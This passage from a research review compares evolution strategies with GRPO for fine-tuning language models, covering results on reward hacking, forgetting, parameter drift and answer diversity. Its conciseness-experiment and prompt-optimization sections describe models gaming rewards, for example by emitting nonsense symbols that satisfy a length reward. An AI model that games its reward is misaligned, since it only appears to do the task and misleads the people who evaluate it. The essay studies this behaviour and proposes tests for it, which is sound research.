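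Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, suggest why so few copies are enough. They added random noise to Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that it improved task scores more often in larger models. If one random change in ten helps, a population of 30 contains about three helpful ones, however many parameters the model has. The old argument still applies to untrained networks, where good solutions are far away and rare.

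Gan and Isola even dropped the repeated updates. They made 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of a model, kept the best 50 and took a vote among them on each answer. This mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training compute. However, some of the gain came from better formatting, and all 50 models have to run on every question. The result makes the success of evolution strategies less surprising and suggests that pretraining contributes more to it than the choice of optimizer does.

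### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues based their claim about reward hacking on a different task. They tuned Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers, rewarding each answer only for how close its length was to that of the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", the target was "Red", so three random symbols would have earned the same reward.

Some GRPO runs exploited this loophole by producing short strings of nonsense symbols when the KL penalty was absent or weak ($\beta = 0.01$). Stronger penalties prevented this. Evolution strategies produced no nonsense even without a KL penalty. Their best setting had a slightly higher average reward than any GRPO setting (0.919 against 0.911), at about half the KL divergence from the original model.

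The main comparison covers two settings for evolution strategies, with four runs each. None of the eight runs showed hacking, but the true rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The loophole also offered unusually little incentive to hack, because nonsense scored no better than a correct short answer.

### Rewarding a whole neighbourhood

Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that evolution strategies optimize the average score of all the models near $\theta$:

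$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

A hack that depends on exact parameter values would then earn little reward. Suppose an honest model scores 0.8, and so do its noisy copies. A hacking model scores 1, but only one in ten of its noisy copies can still perform the hack, and the rest score 0. Its copies average 0.1, so evolution strategies would favour the honest model, even though the hacking model itself scores higher.

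This is still a hypothesis, and it assumes that hacks are more fragile than honest solutions, which Qiu and colleagues did not measure. If nine in ten perturbed copies still used the hack, the average reward in the neighbourhood would be 0.9 and evolution strategies would favour the hack. Many hacks may be that robust, since there are many ways to write a program that returns an empty list.

They also suggest that GRPO finds hacks more easily because it picks every token at random, and one nonsense symbol is enough to earn a reward. In their experiments, the noisy copies always chose the most likely token. The difference might therefore come entirely from how the models chose tokens during training, rather than from the neighbourhood.

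Training without backpropagation does not by itself prevent reward hacking. Lehman and colleagues collected examples of evolved programs that exploited their scores without it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites a model's instructions and leaves its parameters unchanged. On tasks with loopholes, it wrote instructions that described the hacks in plain language. People can at least read such instructions and delete the hacks, which they cannot do with random changes to billions of parameters.

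### Forgetting and drift

Four months after the Cognizant paper, researchers at Berkeley got different results with the same evolution strategies code. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on four tasks and two small models. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 percentage points.

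Both teams had tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown. In the first study, evolution strategies reached 37.3 per cent and GRPO reached 14.8. In the second, evolution strategies reached 53.0 per cent and GRPO reached 56.4. Most of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported on this model therefore seems to come from a weak GRPO baseline. On a later conference poster, they describe their method as "competitive" with strong reinforcement learning baselines in mathematics, and they still list a lower tendency to reward hacking among the method's advantages.

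While training the model on Countdown, Abdi and colleagues also tested a skill it already had, choosing a plausible continuation of a passage. Under evolution strategies, accuracy on this test fell about 10 per cent from its best level, and much of the decline came after Countdown performance had stopped improving. Accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the model's parameters about a thousand times as far from their starting values as GRPO had, and they attributed the forgetting to this drift.

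Hoy and colleagues examined the drift in Qwen3-4B. Most of it turned out to be a random walk. Many directions in parameter space hardly affect the task, so nothing in the score corrects the noise there, and it accumulates. For $T$ updates of a model with $d$ parameters, they derived

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $T = 100$, $N = 30$ and four billion parameters), this predicts a distance of 86.6; they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the same model a distance of 1.0. The two methods' updates were almost at right angles, yet models with parameters partway between the two results worked about as well as either.

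A direction in weight space that doesn't affect performance on Countdown may still affect other abilities. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in a row, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. But evolution strategies raised its instruction-following score by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3. When they trained models on one task at a time, evolution strategies produced higher accuracy than GRPO on all four tasks.

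The study also shows that Qiu and colleagues' finding of low KL divergence does not always hold. On Countdown, evolution strategies changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did. But in the next stage, training on mathematics with evolution strategies shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by a median KL divergence of 0.31, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. Measuring only the trained task would miss such side effects.

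Qiu's laboratory replied in May with *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that older skills often recovered later in the same training run, and that GRPO could also cause severe forgetting, for example when used to train a model on logic puzzles. On average, though, evolution strategies caused more forgetting. Using more copies reduced forgetting, as the formula for the random walk suggests. After training on Countdown, average accuracy on other tasks fell by 5.2 points with a population of 30 but only 0.6 with 128. Pulling the parameters back slightly towards their starting values at every step had similar benefits and took less computation. The KL penalty has a similar purpose but acts on the probabilities of responses.

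Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that drift causes the forgetting. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, they measured 41 to 44 times as much drift under evolution strategies as under GRPO in four models, but the models largely kept their other skills. Undoing most of the smaller parameter changes also removed little of the improvement on the task. The group suspects that Abdi's model had overfitted its training set of only 200 examples. Schweighofer and colleagues' results with larger populations count against overfitting as the whole explanation, because they also trained on 200 examples and saw much less forgetting when they reduced the noise.

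### One good answer or many different ones

Ba and colleagues also gave each model several attempts at a question. The table shows the percentage of questions solved on the first try and within 32 tries, averaged over several tests:

| Model | Original, 1 try | GRPO, 1 try | Evolution strategies, 1 try | Original, 32 tries | GRPO, 32 tries | Evolution strategies, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
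| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO was better for a user who asks once, and evolution strategies were better when a program can check many attempts, though in that case the gain over the original model was small. GRPO tends to concentrate on a few kinds of successful answer, which is what Korbak and colleagues would expect from training that maximizes reward without a KL penalty.

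In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On three mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned with evolution strategies failed 24 problems that the original model had solved. A publicly available version tuned with reinforcement learning failed 106, and in more than a quarter of those cases it gave almost the same wrong answer every time. This study also comes from Cognizant, which promotes evolution strategies to businesses as a simpler and cheaper way to tune models (Cognizant, 2026). Ba's group had no such commercial interest, so its similar results strengthen the evidence.

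### Whether the tool transferred

Evolution strategies can scale to language models because most dimensions of a large pretrained model barely affect a given task. The earlier belief that they could not scale assumed that a search must cope with every dimension. Processing time is still an obstacle, and *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often take many hours of it.

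Several groups have reduced the computing resources the method needs. EGGROLL, the algorithm in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), builds the noise for each matrix of parameters from much smaller matrices. In the simplest case, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that, under a simplified model, this shortcut adds only about 0.1 per cent to the sampling variance at that size. They then halved the number of tests per direction and tried the modified method on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Other work combines evolution strategies with reinforcement learning. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) uses noisy copies of the model to write varied responses, then updates the model with a GRPO-style rule.

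Nearly all this evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. *EvoPref* (2026) applies a related evolutionary search to alignment, to find a varied collection of models that do well on several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Its scores come from reward models and the safety classifier Llama Guard, which the paper calls imperfect measures of alignment. Its main results are for models with 7 billion parameters. The paper also warns that the search could produce harmful models, so people would have to inspect the collection before using it. Evolution strategies can therefore raise a language model's scores, but there is little evidence yet that they make a model better aligned.

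### How to test the reward-hacking claim

A proper test needs a loophole that yields more reward than doing the task as intended, and a separate measure of true quality. Countdown-Code provides both for programming tasks. For reward models, researchers could reuse the gold model and proxies from Aouad and colleagues, tune the same language model against the same proxy with each method, and track the gold score.

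Researchers should compare evolution strategies and GRPO at equal proxy scores. Otherwise, the method that learns more slowly may seem less prone to reward hacking only because it has optimized less. The starting model also matters, because earlier reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could hide or distort reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore studied models from before such training became standard. GRPO would need well-chosen settings, and both methods should pick tokens in the same way. Thirty runs without reward hacking would put the hacking rate below about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

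Researchers could test the neighbourhood hypothesis with less compute by taking some models that learned to hack under GRPO and some honest ones, adding as much noise as evolution strategies use, and counting how many of the noisy copies behave as before. If the hypothesis is right, the hacks should disappear more often than the honest skills, and training with larger noise should lead to less hacking. If the hacks persist as often as the honest skills, the clean results in the conciseness experiment need another explanation, such as how tokens were selected from the copies' outputs.
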